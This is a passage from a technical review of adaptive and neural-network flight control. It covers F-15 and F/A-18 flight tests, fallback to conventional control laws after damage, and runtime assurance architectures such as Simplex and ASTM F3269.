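A shared sensor or a mistaken assumption in the simulator could have a similar effect. If r is 10⁻⁴ and one bad command in 100 has a cause that also defeats the monitor or the fallback, those cases alone produce 10⁻⁶ catastrophes per hour, a thousand times the target. The developer would have to find and remove the shared cause, because making the monitor more reliable against other faults would not reduce that figure.

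## Are conventional control laws a safe fallback on a damaged aircraft?

On a damaged aircraft, reversion may give control to software designed for an aircraft with all its surfaces working. Pilots also most want the network after damage, so a monitor could disengage the only controller able to keep the aircraft flying.

Bosworth describes an aircraft that departed from controlled flight in 1984 after its wing-sweep angle changed without the matching transfer of fuel, a change that its control system could not handle. The cause was a configuration error, but damage that moves the centre of gravity or removes part of the tail could have a similar effect.

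### What happened to a simulated failure at reversion

The F-15 tests did not try the conventional control laws on a damaged aircraft. Napolitano and colleagues state that in their monitor scheme, switching back to the conventional laws removed the simulated failure, whether the pilot or the monitor made the switch, so those laws took over an aircraft whose control surfaces all worked.

The evidence for the system that flew is less direct. Bomben and colleagues describe reversion during a simulated failure as a transition to the "baseline aircraft", and the jolt they feared makes sense if the frozen stabilator began to move again. Neither they nor Larson and colleagues explicitly say that the flight software removed the simulated failure, but there was little reason to keep it in place after an unexpected disengagement.

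This matters for interpreting the smooth disengagements in flight. Let d be the pitch acceleration that a jammed surface adds, and c the correction that opposes it. In steady flight,

d + c = 0

Reversion during a simulated failure removed both the disturbance d and the correction c, so the two should have balanced again once the surfaces settled. After real damage, reversion would remove the network's share of c but leave d in place until the conventional control laws built up their own correction.

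Suppose the network was supplying a steady correction of 150 deg/s², as in the earlier example of a frozen stabilator. If reversion removed that correction and nothing replaced it, the aircraft would gain 15 degrees per second of pitch rate in a tenth of a second, almost three times what a hardover could add before reversion with the F-15's pre-failure settings. The floating limiter would not soften the change, because it restricts the commands the network sends and has no effect on their removal.

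The West Virginia simulator could also produce permanent failures, which stayed in place when the mode changed. If the system detected one, the monitor treated it as a fault in the aircraft and triggered reversion. Napolitano and colleagues say in one place that this applied to control surfaces generally, but in another they exclude the stabilators and canards, so it is unclear how the system responded to a jammed stabilator. Ending the experiment after a real failure was sensible in a research flight, but an operational system would need to keep using the network, since real failures are the reason for carrying it.

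In the tests with failures, "network off" meant that the fixed research controller flew the aircraft alone. The pilots' ratings and the stability margins therefore do not show how the conventional control laws would have handled the same failures.

### Three combinations of aircraft and network

Reversion helps when the aircraft is healthy and the network is faulty. The conventional control laws suit the aircraft, and the pilot loses little if the alarm is false.

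If the aircraft is damaged and the network is working properly, reversion usually does harm. The pilot might lose only some precision, or might lose control altogether if the conventional laws cannot fly the aircraft with its remaining control surfaces. One exception is the roll oscillation that Bosworth and Williams-Hayes analysed, in which the pilot would have been better off without the network.

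In one failure in the West Virginia simulations, the right stabilator locked at +8 degrees. Only the two more elaborate networks could handle this failure, and the fixed dynamic inversion controller could not control the aircraft alone. The simulator's conventional control laws also used dynamic inversion, so reverting to them from one of the successful networks would probably have caused a loss of control if the failure had been permanent. The run had no pilot input, though, and a pilot might have done better.

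Whether conventional control laws are safer than a faulty network on a damaged aircraft depends on how the network fails and how well those laws can control the aircraft. A hardover can overload the airframe so quickly that even poor conventional laws are preferable. A slow drift or mild oscillation may be less dangerous than a fallback that cannot keep the aircraft under control.

In the closest test, Larson and colleagues simulated hardovers with a canard or stabilator failure already present, but they do not say whether the failure remained after reversion. If it did, the conventional control laws recovered a damaged aircraft; otherwise the aircraft was intact, and the runs provide little evidence on whether these laws are a safe fallback after damage.

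A monitor may also struggle to tell a sound network from a faulty one on a damaged aircraft, because damage itself produces large errors and large corrections. Suppose an alarm occurs, and p is the probability that the network really is faulty. Let S_s be the chance of landing safely with a sound network, S_f the chance with a faulty one, and S_c the chance with the conventional control laws. Reversion is the better choice when

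p > (S_s − S_c) / (S_s − S_f)

assuming that a sound network gives a better chance than a faulty one. To take invented numbers, let S_s be 0.9 and S_f be zero. If damage is light and S_c is 0.8, reversion is right once the probability of a fault exceeds about 11%. If damage is severe and S_c is 0.3, the figure is 67%. On a healthy aircraft, where S_s and S_c are nearly equal, it is close to zero. A monitor with one fixed setting would therefore be too slow to act on a healthy aircraft or too quick on a badly damaged one.

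### A more tolerant fallback

One option is to design a fixed controller that can tolerate some damage. The F-15 results partly support this, since the pilots flew all three stabilator failures with the research controller alone. Bomben and colleagues credit much of its robustness to its integrators, which act on the accumulated error. They say this made the network's full contribution difficult to determine.

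Simulations gave similar results. In *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft* (2006), Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues locked the right stabilator 4 degrees from trim and applied pre-programmed roll commands. The neural network reduced the unwanted change in normal acceleration by about 40% and improved roll tracking somewhat. After a canard failure with a multiplier of −0.5, the aircraft was stable without the network but overshot two or three times. The network helped in both cases, but the fixed controller did not lose control of the aircraft without it.

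An early version of the research controller tolerated damage even better. Its high gains provided most of the compensation, and the network played only a minor role. However, it did not filter out the airframe's vibrations well enough, so the team lowered the gains. Bomben and colleagues report that robustness to failures then became much harder to achieve and the network had to contribute more. A design change that makes a fallback more tolerant of damage can therefore make it less safe on undamaged aircraft, which account for nearly all flying.

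A more advanced fixed controller is not always a better fallback either. An entry in NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) on problems with dynamic inversion and surface failures records that engineers had tuned the original controller's gains for an aircraft with no failure. With a stabilator frozen, the controller's advance calculations added to the cross-coupling. Bomben and colleagues say that a simpler conventional controller would not have added to it in this way.

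This is the best argument for keeping the conventional control laws as the fallback, even after damage. But it concerns only one source of trouble, and the paper reports no flight comparison of the two controllers with the same control surface failed.

Any fixed controller can also handle only so much damage, although better design can raise that limit. At the most severe canard setting, Bosworth measured a gain margin of 0.6 dB with the network off, so losing about 7% more of the gain would have made the aircraft unstable.

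### Stepping down in stages

Reversion could also happen in stages. The yellow flag in the West Virginia scheme provided a first stage by removing the simulated failure, but software cannot free a stabilator that has actually jammed.

The F-15 already had the parts needed to revert in two stages. The monitors could have switched off the network and left the fixed research controller flying on its redundant processors, then moved to the conventional control laws only if that failed. Pilots had already flown the research controller with the failures present. If the network's computer had a fault on a damaged aircraft, this intermediate stage would probably have been safer than going directly to control laws that nobody had tested with the damage.

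Turning off the network but keeping the research controller would help less if a bad sensor misled both. Engineers would also have to test another switch and decide how long to wait before using it. If the aircraft is already diverging, there may not be time for a second attempt at recovery.

### Keeping what the network has learned

The flight control computers could stop the learning and keep the current weights instead of discarding the network's correction. The network would then be a fixed controller already adjusted to the damage, and it could no longer increase its own gains in response to an oscillation. The F-15 had part of this mechanism, because its limiter could send a signal to stop learning. But if the clipping continued, the system soon reverted to conventional control laws and removed the correction entirely.

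The 2006 networks had only 23 weights, so redundant computers could store a copy and reproduce the correction if the research computer failed. But it is hard to choose which copy to keep, because the latest weights may contain errors and an older set may lack useful changes. With the stabilator frozen at trim, one pilot noticed a significant improvement after the first 30 seconds of formation flying. Bomben and colleagues found that the weights had changed significantly by then, so a copy from 30 seconds earlier would have missed the improvement.

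Frozen weights also become less suitable as the flight condition changes. The moment from a surface jammed at a fixed angle is roughly proportional to dynamic pressure, and so to the square of the airspeed. A disturbance of 100 deg/s² at 350 knots, the speed at which the F-15 pilots assessed the failures, would fall to about 25 deg/s² at 175 knots. A correction frozen at 100 deg/s² would then be about 75 deg/s² too large, and the feedback compensator would have to cancel the excess. Freezing is therefore more promising for the first seconds after an alarm than for the whole flight to landing.

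### A fixed controller with an adaptive one added

Crespo, Matsutani and Annaswamy, in *Design of a Model Reference Adaptive Controller for an Unmanned Air Vehicle*, pair a fixed controller for normal conditions with an adaptive one for abnormal conditions. They designed it for the Generic Transport Model, a scaled-down transport aircraft that NASA's Langley Research Center developed, and tested it in simulation. The controllers run together, and their commands add:

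u = u_nom + u_ada

Here u_nom comes from the fixed controller, which had already flown, and u_ada from the adaptive one. The adaptive controller is designed to make the aircraft respond as it normally does under the fixed controller, so in principle it has little to correct until something changes. The fixed controller always gives both engines the same thrust, but the adaptive one can vary each engine's thrust separately to help steer a damaged aircraft.

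Adding an adaptive controller to a fixed one avoids having to switch controllers when damage occurs, but the fixed controller is not a safe fallback in every condition. In one simulation, the elevators lost half their effectiveness, and the aircraft lost much of its roll damping and pitch stiffness (its tendency to return to its original angle of attack). The fixed controller could not stabilise it in pitch. With the adaptive controller added, the aircraft was stable and followed roll commands much better. A monitor that removed the adaptive command, u_ada, in that condition would have left the aircraft unstable in pitch.

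The result reversed when Crespo and colleagues added 60 milliseconds of delay to the command link, apparently on an undamaged aircraft. The fixed controller followed its commands with little oscillation, while the adaptive one made the response unacceptable. In another run with no failure, a 2 Hz error in the bandwidth of one reference-model filter made tracking steadily worse, and they say it would eventually have led to instability. Removing the adaptive controller would have been right in both cases, so a monitor would need to distinguish such cases from real damage.

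*An Adaptive Control Technology for Flight Safety*, by Crespo, Matsutani and Annaswamy, compares how severe a fault each design could tolerate before it violated a requirement, such as a limit on structural load. The adaptive design, which they call overly aggressive, improved only three of these margins, by 3% to 26%, all for a combined loss of pitch stiffness and roll damping. It left the others unchanged or reduced them.

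In the left aileron simulations, the fixed controller kept structural loads within the requirement at every setting tested, even with the aileron locked at its limit. The adaptive design became unstable when the aileron still had about 5% of its normal effect. This happened too abruptly for a pilot to react, so an automatic monitor would have had to trigger reversion before the instability developed. Because each controller flew its own simulation from the start, the results do not show whether the fixed controller could have recovered an aircraft that the adaptive one had already upset.

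Crespo and colleagues also used a form of freezing. They set the learning rates to zero in "dead zones", where delays or model inaccuracies would make the controller adapt incorrectly. This protects a healthy aircraft, but they acknowledge that it reduces the controller's ability to compensate for damage.

### Rushby's objection

All these replies require engineers to decide how much damage the fallback must withstand. Rushby argues that certification always rests on such assumptions, and that the problem is conceptually standard as long as the damage stays within them. If the damage exceeds them, simulation can give only weak assurance. But he thinks useful assumptions are almost impossible to state. An engineer might assume that part of one control surface is lost, but would also need to know whether it came off cleanly or was still flapping. He concludes that engineers may as well assume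 an undamaged aircraft.

This goes too far for some failures. A stabilator jammed within a stated range of angles is a definite condition, so engineers can test the conventional control laws against it. They could then claim the fallback is safe for that failure without claiming anything about a flapping surface. Rushby would reply that for a single failed actuator it is better to build in more fault tolerance. He similarly argues for a better aircraft in response to two accidents that supporters of adaptive control often cite, the Sioux City DC-10, which lost its hydraulics, and the Pittsburgh 737, whose rudder went hard over. That is reasonable for faults in the aircraft's own equipment, but less helpful against damage from outside.

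He also considers using one adaptive controller all the time and certifying it only for the undamaged aircraft. This avoids the need to switch controllers, and he thinks an automatic switch would be impossible to certify. However, it exposes every flight to the risks of a learning controller, and he attributes the fatal crash of an X-15 research aircraft to adaptive control.

Rushby proposes proving the adaptive component and the classical controller safe together. The classical controller guarantees stability if the adaptation stays small, and the adaptation is guaranteed to stay small if the classical controller works properly. The argument would be circular unless engineers also showed that both conditions hold at the start and that neither can fail first. A monitor could keep the adaptation small in normal flight, and Rushby suggests removing the monitor in a "Hail Mary" situation, a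 last attempt to save the aircraft.

The inequality above implies that this can be the right decision even when the network is probably faulty. If the conventional control laws offer no chance of landing, even a small chance with the network is better. But someone has to recognise the situation correctly, and the option to remove the monitor must not endanger a healthy aircraft. Rushby adds that the adaptive software would still not comply with DO-178B.

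He is more optimistic about using adaptive control to improve trim and reduce gain scheduling, which he says often involves as many as 30 sets of gains. Crude fixed controllers could keep the aircraft within its flight envelope while an adaptive controller improved performance inside it. The aircraft would be undamaged when a fixed controller took over, so the fixed controller would have to be safe only in conditions engineers had already tested.

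## How have later flight tests bounded adaptive and learned controllers?

After the F-15, NASA moved its adaptive control research to an F/A-18 and gave experimental controllers full authority over the control surfaces, but kept the aircraft slow enough that a hardover should not break it. In F/A-18 tests reported in 2006, US Navy engineers let an adaptive controller correct only the pilot's commands. More recently, German and Dutch researchers flew a controller that learned to control a small passenger jet one axis at a time, with no initial model of the aircraft.

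### A slower aircraft instead of a smaller command

*Capability Description for NASA's F/A-18 TN 853 as a Testbed* (Hanson, 2009) describes how NASA connected the experiments to the aircraft. Each of the flight control system's four channels had a production processor that ran the conventional control laws and an added research processor that could take control from it. A separate research computer held the experiments. Unlike the F-15's single-string computer, it had two units running the same software, so comparing them could reveal a failed component but not a software mistake.

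The main monitor ran in the research processors. If a measured quantity left its fixed range, or part of the system failed, control returned automatically to the production processors. Pavlock, Larson and Less, in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, say that the research processors monitored all commands, whichever controller had produced them. The limits that Hanson lists, though, concern the aircraft's flight condition and motion, like those of the F-15's envelope monitor:

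| Quantity | F-15, wider envelope | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | About 15,000 to 31,000 ft |
| Highest dynamic pressure | 733 lb/ft² | 227.5 lb/ft² |
| Normal acceleration | −2 to 5 g | −1.5 to 4 g |
| Lateral acceleration | −1 to 1 g | −1 to 1 g |
| Roll rate | −300 to 300°/s | −200 to 200°/s |

(Hanson gives the altitude limits as air pressures, converted here with the standard atmosphere.)

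The dynamic pressure limit matters most because a given deflection produces only about 31% as much force at 227.5 pounds per square foot as at 733. NASA's analysis predicted that a hardover anywhere inside the F/A-18's envelope would stay within the aircraft's load limits. Engineers could therefore protect the structure without having to distinguish a hardover from a large but useful correction, a requirement that had made the F-15's floating limiter hard to tune.

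Engineers could also test the experiments less. NASA's Dryden centre had its own software levels for research flights, separate from the civil levels in DO-178B. Engineers developed the disengagement limits to Dryden's Level A, for safety-critical software, and locked them so that experimenters could not change them. They generally tested the experiments that controlled the aircraft to Level B, which covered software critical to the mission but not to safety and required a simpler development process. This reasoning is similar to that in DO-178B's section on safety monitoring.

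NASA kept a floating limiter on the F/A-18, but Pavlock and colleagues report that it ran in the research computer, alongside the experiments. A fault there might have both corrupted a command and disabled the limiter. That would have been a serious weakness on the F-15, but the F/A-18's limiter was an extra precaution because the structure was supposed to survive a hardover without it.

Even within the restricted envelope, a bad command could throw the aircraft out of control. Pavlock and colleagues say that the envelope left enough height to recover from unusual attitudes, and Hanson points to the F/A-18's well-understood behaviour after a loss of control. NASA therefore relied more on its fallback than it had on the F-15, where the limiter was meant to prevent a large upset. This was reasonable because the F/A-18 was intact, and its failures were simulated in the research system and ended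 when the production processors took over.

Hanson also lists fading to and from the experimental control laws as a task of the research processors. At these low dynamic pressures, the airframe could presumably withstand a bad command that faded out instead of stopping at once.

### Adding to commands and replacing them

The research computer could affect the aircraft's control in two modes. In the mixed mode, the research processors ran a copy of the conventional control laws, and the research computer added corrections to either the pilot's inputs or the copied laws' surface commands. In the other mode, its surface commands replaced those of the copied laws. A third setting excluded the research computer's commands so that engineers could first check in flight that the copy behaved like the original.

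When the pilot armed the system, the research processors began calculating commands while the production processors still flew the aircraft. The research processors took control only when the pilot engaged them. Routing commands through the research computer added 12.5 milliseconds of delay for most surfaces and 25 for the rudders, compared with 50 to 60 for the F-15 network's commands.

NASA's adaptive controllers apparently flew in the replacement mode. As on the F-15, they assisted a fixed dynamic inversion controller, but this one ran alongside them in the research computer and calculated commands for ten control surfaces. NASA thus gave up the three-number connection it had used on the F-15. Miller (2014), in *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)*, confirms that the research systems had full authority over the surfaces and the throttles.

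### What the F/A-18 flights showed

NASA finished ten research flights with the adaptive controllers in January 2011. It wanted to know whether a very simple adaptive controller could pass ordinary flight qualification and still be useful. The simplest version had, in effect, one adjustable parameter each for pitch and roll, and the most complex had two for each. Trying five values of each parameter at one flight condition would take 25 simulation runs for the simplest version and 625 for the most complex. The 2006 F-15 networks had 23 weights, too many to check this way.

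Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues report in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers* that all three versions of the simpler controller improved handling ratings for the first part of a tracking task after a simulated 80% loss of pitch damping, the aircraft's natural resistance to pitching motion. With the fixed controller alone, one pilot had to work so hard to control the pitch that he lost too much airspeed to finish the task. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues also found improvements with a frozen left stabilator in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*. The most complex version restored satisfactory handling in another failure, in which sideways stick movements also pitched the aircraft. Miller judges the improvements similar to those on the F-15, with a much less complex controller.

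However, the most complex version made handling worse on a healthy aircraft, a case for which NASA had set a "do no harm" requirement. The one pilot who tried it without a failure rated it 5 on the Cooper-Harper scale for getting the sight onto the target and found that the nose kept overshooting.

The worst event came with the middle version, which had only two parameters but a more elaborate learning rule. Leaving out constants and a term that restrains growth, its roll parameter θ changed at the rate

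θ̇ = e p / (1 + N p²)

where e is the difference between the desired and actual roll rates, p is the actual roll rate, and N is a constant that slows learning during fast rolls. The rule works well when e and p vary together. If something outside the aircraft keeps e at one sign, the parameter simply follows the direction of the roll.

During a formation task with a simulated loss of roll damping, air swirling off the other aircraft's wingtip drove an adaptive parameter away from the value that had cancelled the failure. Within a few seconds, the parameter moved to zero, which brought the failure back, and then to the same value with the opposite sign, which doubled the failure's effect. The pilot and the aircraft fell into a severe roll oscillation. Hanson and colleagues say the pilot repeated the task but don't mention any automatic disengagement. They suggest filtering out steady errors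 before the controller learns from them.

This incident limits what the 25 simulation runs could have proved. Even if every value of the parameter were acceptable when held constant, the aircraft could oscillate because of how the value changed. As on the F-15, an oscillation could also prevent accurate flying without triggering the envelope monitor.

Six more flights in 2013 used an F/A-18 to test the adaptive part of the control system for NASA's Space Launch System, a large rocket. The adaptive part raises the controller's gain when the vehicle follows commands poorly and lowers it when it detects unwanted oscillation. Lowering the gain addresses the rising gain Bosworth had seen on the F-15. In one test, the team deliberately made the controller excite real bending in the F/A-18's fuselage. The adaptive part reduced the vibration, but the gain then overshot and let the vibration return.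 Miller also reports that when pilots flew aggressively to improve tracking, the software misclassified their inputs as unwanted oscillation and reduced the gain, which in effect counteracted their efforts.

Adaptation caused less trouble when it was used for the more modest task of adjusting trim. In six flights before the rocket tests, software adjusted the trim positions of the control surfaces to minimise fuel flow. It typically reduced the flow by 1% to 2%, and the pilots said it did not affect ride quality. This fits Rushby's view that trim is a more promising use of adaptive control than saving a damaged aircraft.

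### Correcting the pilot's commands

The Navy's controller corresponds to the first option in NASA's mixed mode, which applies the correction to the pilot's inputs. *Retrofit Reconfigurable Flight Control System and the F/A-18C* (Doyle, 2006) explains that the controller compared the aircraft's response with a model of the desired response and supplemented the pilot's commands to reduce the difference, without directly moving the control surfaces. The Navy chose this design to reduce the work of verification and certification.

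This arrangement is attractive because the conventional control laws stay between the adaptive controller and the control surfaces. Any protection those laws apply to a pilot's inputs, such as a limit on how hard the aircraft can turn, should also apply to the adaptive controller's correction. A faulty controller could still do roughly what a reckless pilot could do with the stick, only faster. Engineers would therefore need to limit the correction or show that the conventional laws make even the worst inputs safe.

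Keeping the conventional laws in the control path also limits how much the adaptive controller can help. Those laws were designed for an intact aircraft, and they still determine which surfaces respond to each command. If an aileron jams, the adaptive controller can command more roll, but it cannot use a new combination of surfaces to produce it. NASA's replacement mode allowed such combinations.

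The results fit that tradeoff. Doyle reports only a modest improvement in flight, within a limited envelope, but a substantial one in simulations of more severe failures. In one simulation, based on a catastrophic failure that had recently occurred in the F/A-18 fleet, the controller reduced the crew's workload and made the aircraft predictable enough to recover. Because the severe failures were simulated, the evidence is weakest for the cases that would most justify carrying such a controller.

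### A controller that learns from nothing

Konatala, Milz and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology, tested a controller based on reinforcement learning on the Cessna Citation II mentioned earlier. In reinforcement learning, software improves its actions by reducing a measured penalty. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft* (2024) reports 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023. CS-25 is the European certification standard for large aeroplanes.

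The controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft and no memory of earlier trials. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, it did not try to follow a target while the software estimated how the aircraft responded to test movements of the control surfaces. The controller then used these estimates to follow computer-generated pitch or roll rates.

Konatala and colleagues restricted the controller to one axis at a time, either pitch or roll, and kept the surfaces for the other axis at trim. Pilots trimmed the aircraft before each trial and did not fly through the controller. Airspeeds ranged from 91 to 106 metres per second, and the available airspace limited the length of each trial. The team does not state how large a command the controller could send, where any automatic monitor ran or what would trigger a takeover, so these details cannot be compared with NASA's.

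Five of the 21 trials were marked as failing to meet the design requirements. In two, the software had learned the aircraft's response with the wrong sign. Such a controller pushes the nose down when it should push it up, and pushes harder as the error grows. A cap would limit the size of the command but would not correct its direction. In two other trials the aircraft deviated from level flight, and in the fifth the response oscillated.

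Five of the first 10 trials failed, when the controller learned in stages and then held its settings fixed, but none of the last 11 failed, when it learned continuously. Continuous learning may be the better method, but the team had also gained experience by then, and the team attributed one of the earlier failures to too short a learning period. Eleven successes are also few enough that, if the trials were independent and equally difficult, they would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 24% at 95% confidence.

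To test adaptation, the pilots lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps and retrimmed the aircraft before engaging the controller. The controller then learned each new configuration from scratch. It still followed roll commands, though with slight oscillation when the flaps were fully extended. The trials therefore show that one method can learn several configurations of an aircraft, but not that it can cope with a sudden failure in flight, when the pilot may not have 20 seconds for it to learn.

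NASA's Learn-to-Fly project also depended on a model built in the air. *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, by Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, describes two methods that identify the aircraft's aerodynamics in real time and adjust the controller to match. Engineers can check the model as well as the commands in such a design, because they know beforehand which sign certain parts of the model must have. A simple sign check before engagement might have caught the Citation's two inverted models.

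### Limits on where the aircraft goes

Engineers can check the outcome of some learned functions directly. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes Collins Aerospace's work on a neural network that used camera images to estimate an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway and guide its steering. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system relied on the estimate with the highest confidence. If the aircraft was likely to exceed the permitted distance, the system slowed or stopped it.

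In a taxiing demonstration, engineers deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Stopping is usually a safe response during taxiing, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. For the next problem, collision avoidance, Cofer therefore proposed a baseline avoidance function to take over from the network. He also asked whether engineers could really make the monitors and the backup easier to verify than the network. They probably can when the monitor checks distance from a centreline. It is less clear that they can for collision avoidance, because the safety of a turn depends on what the other aircraft does next.

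### Wider commands in narrower conditions

Later flight tests used different kinds of limits from those on the F-15. NASA's F/A-18 tests allowed much wider commands but a narrower range of flight conditions. The Navy restricted how corrections reached the control surfaces, and the Citation team restricted the task. NASA's approach makes it simplest to argue that the airframe is protected, but it is also the hardest to use in service, because an airliner cannot stay below a quarter of its normal dynamic pressure in case its software fails. The restrictions even kept NASA's pilots from trying an approach and landing with the experimental control laws, although a damaged aircraft would eventually have to land.

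The main accounts of NASA's F/A-18 tests and the Citation trials don't give the number of unplanned takeovers. Pavlock and colleagues describe deliberate checks of manual and automatic disengagement during the first F/A-18 flights, but give no count of disengagements after that. The Citation's five failed trials can't be used as a count of takeovers, because a controller can miss its target without anyone taking over. The earlier F-15 team at least mentioned, though vaguely, a few disengagements in aggressive flying.

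## How did capping and reversion become runtime assurance?

While NASA was flying the F-15, other engineers were developing the same basic arrangement, which they later called runtime assurance. In their papers, they trace the idea to computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, and the published record does not show that it came from the F-15. Runtime assurance became the subject of an aviation standard in 2017.

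### Two separate histories

In the 1990s, Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh, Danbing Seto and others at Carnegie Mellon developed Simplex, an architecture for control software. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler, trusted one stands by. Decision software switches to the simpler controller before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from. One early aim was to let engineers upgrade control software while the machine was running, so that a bad upgrade would reduce performance somewhat without making the machine unsafe. Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

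The US Air Force Research Laboratory later paid Barron Associates to adapt the approach to autonomous aircraft. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a presentation on that three-year project, starts from Simplex and adds multiple recovery actions. Barron engineers then worked on two NASA studies. One, *Runtime Assurance Protection for Advanced Turbofan Engine Control* by Schierman, Neal and colleagues, credits Sha's work as the inspiration for its framework. The other, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* by Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), reviews Simplex and several variants.

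The Air Force project also supplied design advice for *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016), a study of small-aircraft autopilots. *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance for Small Aircraft* (Skoog and Hook, 2019), a longer report on the same work, also cites older sources. One is Rushby's 1986 paper on safety kernels, which are small trusted programs that enforce safety rules on the rest of the software. Rushby later argued against switching on adaptive controllers after damage.

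Schierman and colleagues, Hook and colleagues, and Skoog and Hook cite no paper on the F-15 network. Skoog may well have known about the project, since he worked at NASA's Armstrong centre, which had flown it under an earlier name. Hook and colleagues also say that engineers were using similar techniques to test experimental aircraft and spacecraft. Schierman and colleagues note that a test aircraft's existing production controller can serve as the fallback, as it did on the F-15. Informal influence is therefore possible, but the citations support only two separate histories, since Larson and colleagues trace the floating limiter to the West Virginia group.

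### The parts of the standard

ASTM International, a standards organisation, first approved standard F3269 in 2017. The next edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), lets developers upgrade the unproven function after initial certification with fewer changes to the approval. ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft wrote the standard mainly for those aircraft, but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

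The standard divides a runtime assurance system into five parts. Most have a counterpart on the F-15:

| Part | Task | F-15 counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally does the job, but lacks the usual evidence of safety | The neural network and the fixed controller it assisted |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and gives the monitor and recovery function only data they can trust | No single counterpart, though the four redundant channels did some of this work |
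| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and chooses which function is in control | The envelope monitor, and the limiter's persistence counter and outer range |
| Switch | Passes on the output of the chosen function only | The reversion logic in the flight control computers |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe after taking over | The conventional control laws |

The fixed research controller belongs with the complex function because reversion removed it along with the network.

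The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and uses a model of the aircraft to check that independent measurements agree. On the F-15, such checks would have reduced the risk from a faulty sensor used by both the network and the envelope monitor.

A person can fill some of these roles. In ASTM F3269's first worked example, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the pilot is the complex function and an autopilot is the recovery function. A pilot's licence is some evidence of competence, but a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness. Another example, a neural-network adaptive controller for an unmanned aircraft, is the closest in subject to the F-15 work, but this similarity does not show that one led to the other.

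The monitor uses two limits. When the system crosses the trigger threshold, the recovery function takes over. If the system also crosses the predefined bounds, which lie further out, runtime assurance has failed. On the F-15, the envelope monitor's ranges acted as the threshold, while the 80% limit on structural load was closer to a predefined bound.

Designers must also prevent harmful jolts during a transfer of control. The standard recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and avoiding frequent switching. It also instructs designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. By that rule, NASA was right to redesign the 2006 network even though the limiter and monitors were already in place.

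### Where the F-15 does not fit

ASTM F3269 requires the switch to have exactly one source at all times, either the complex function or a recovery function. The floating limiter, however, could alter the network's command. When it reduced a pitch command of 300 deg/s² to 52, the result was neither the network's command nor the output of the conventional control laws.

The limiter does not qualify as a second recovery function, because a recovery function must keep the aircraft safe by itself. Treating it as one that supplies 52 deg/s² whenever the network commands more would satisfy the rule about sources, but a steady command of that size would not keep the aircraft safe. The limiter could pass it on only because reversion followed a tenth of a second later. The window's position also depended on the network's earlier commands, so the limiter's output was never independent of the network.

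The input manager can bring a value back within range, but this does not solve the problem either, because the corrected value goes to the monitor while the complex function's output goes straight to the switch. The standard says that some uses will need additional components, and the limiter is best seen as one of these, placed between the network and the switch.

The standard also requires the monitor to be able to return control to the complex function after a takeover if that function's behaviour becomes acceptable again. The published accounts of the F-15 describe no automatic return, which was sensible for a research flight in which staff in the control room wanted to know why the network had disengaged.

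### When the monitor has to act

A monitor that waits until the aircraft is in danger has usually waited too long. The exact condition involves three sets of states, where a state includes the aircraft's motion as well as its attitude:

- S is the set of safe states, those inside the predefined bounds.
- R is the part of S from which the recovery function, if it took over immediately, would keep the aircraft in S from then on.
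- G is the part of R in which the complex function may stay in control. From any state in G, whatever the complex function commands before the takeover is complete, the aircraft will remain in S and still be in R when the recovery function takes over.

The monitor must trigger by the time the system reaches the edge of G. A longer delay makes G smaller, because the complex function has more time to do harm. A weaker recovery function makes R smaller, and therefore G as well.

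Hook and colleagues divide recovery into two steps. A transition controller first brings the aircraft into a region where a certified baseline controller can hold it, and the baseline controller then takes over. Several recovery functions can cover different parts of the flight envelope. However, ASTM F3269 counts a state as covered only if some recovery function can handle it and some monitor can detect misbehaviour there:

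D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

D_RF is the set of states that at least one recovery function covers, and D_M is the set that at least one monitor covers. The designer must keep the system from operating outside D_RTA. For a damaged aircraft that the conventional control laws cannot fly, D_RF is empty.

Skoog and Hook work through an imaginary aircraft that can only roll. It must not bank more than 90 degrees either way. Its roll rate p, in degrees per second, changes as

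dp/dt = u − 2p

where u is the control input, between −90 and 90 deg/s², and 2p is the aircraft's natural resistance to rolling. Suppose the autopilot is rolling it towards the limit when the monitor disconnects it, and the pilot does nothing for t seconds before applying full opposite control. From their equations, the aircraft will roll further by

p/2 − 22.5 ln(1 + p e^(−2t)/45)

Full control produces a steady roll rate of 45 degrees per second. At that rate, the results are:

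| Pilot's response | Further roll | Largest bank angle at which the monitor can safely disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Full opposite control at once | 6.9° | 83.1° |
| Full opposite control after 0.5 s | 15.5° | 74.5° |
| None | 22.5° | 67.5° |

Momentum alone therefore reduces the permitted range by 6.9 degrees, and half a second of reaction time more than doubles that reduction. A delay before disconnection is worse because the autopilot keeps rolling the aircraft. If the monitor needed half a second to detect the fault, the aircraft would roll 22.5 degrees before disconnection and another 6.9 degrees afterward, even if the pilot responded immediately. The monitor would then have to react to a bank angle of about 60.6 degrees.

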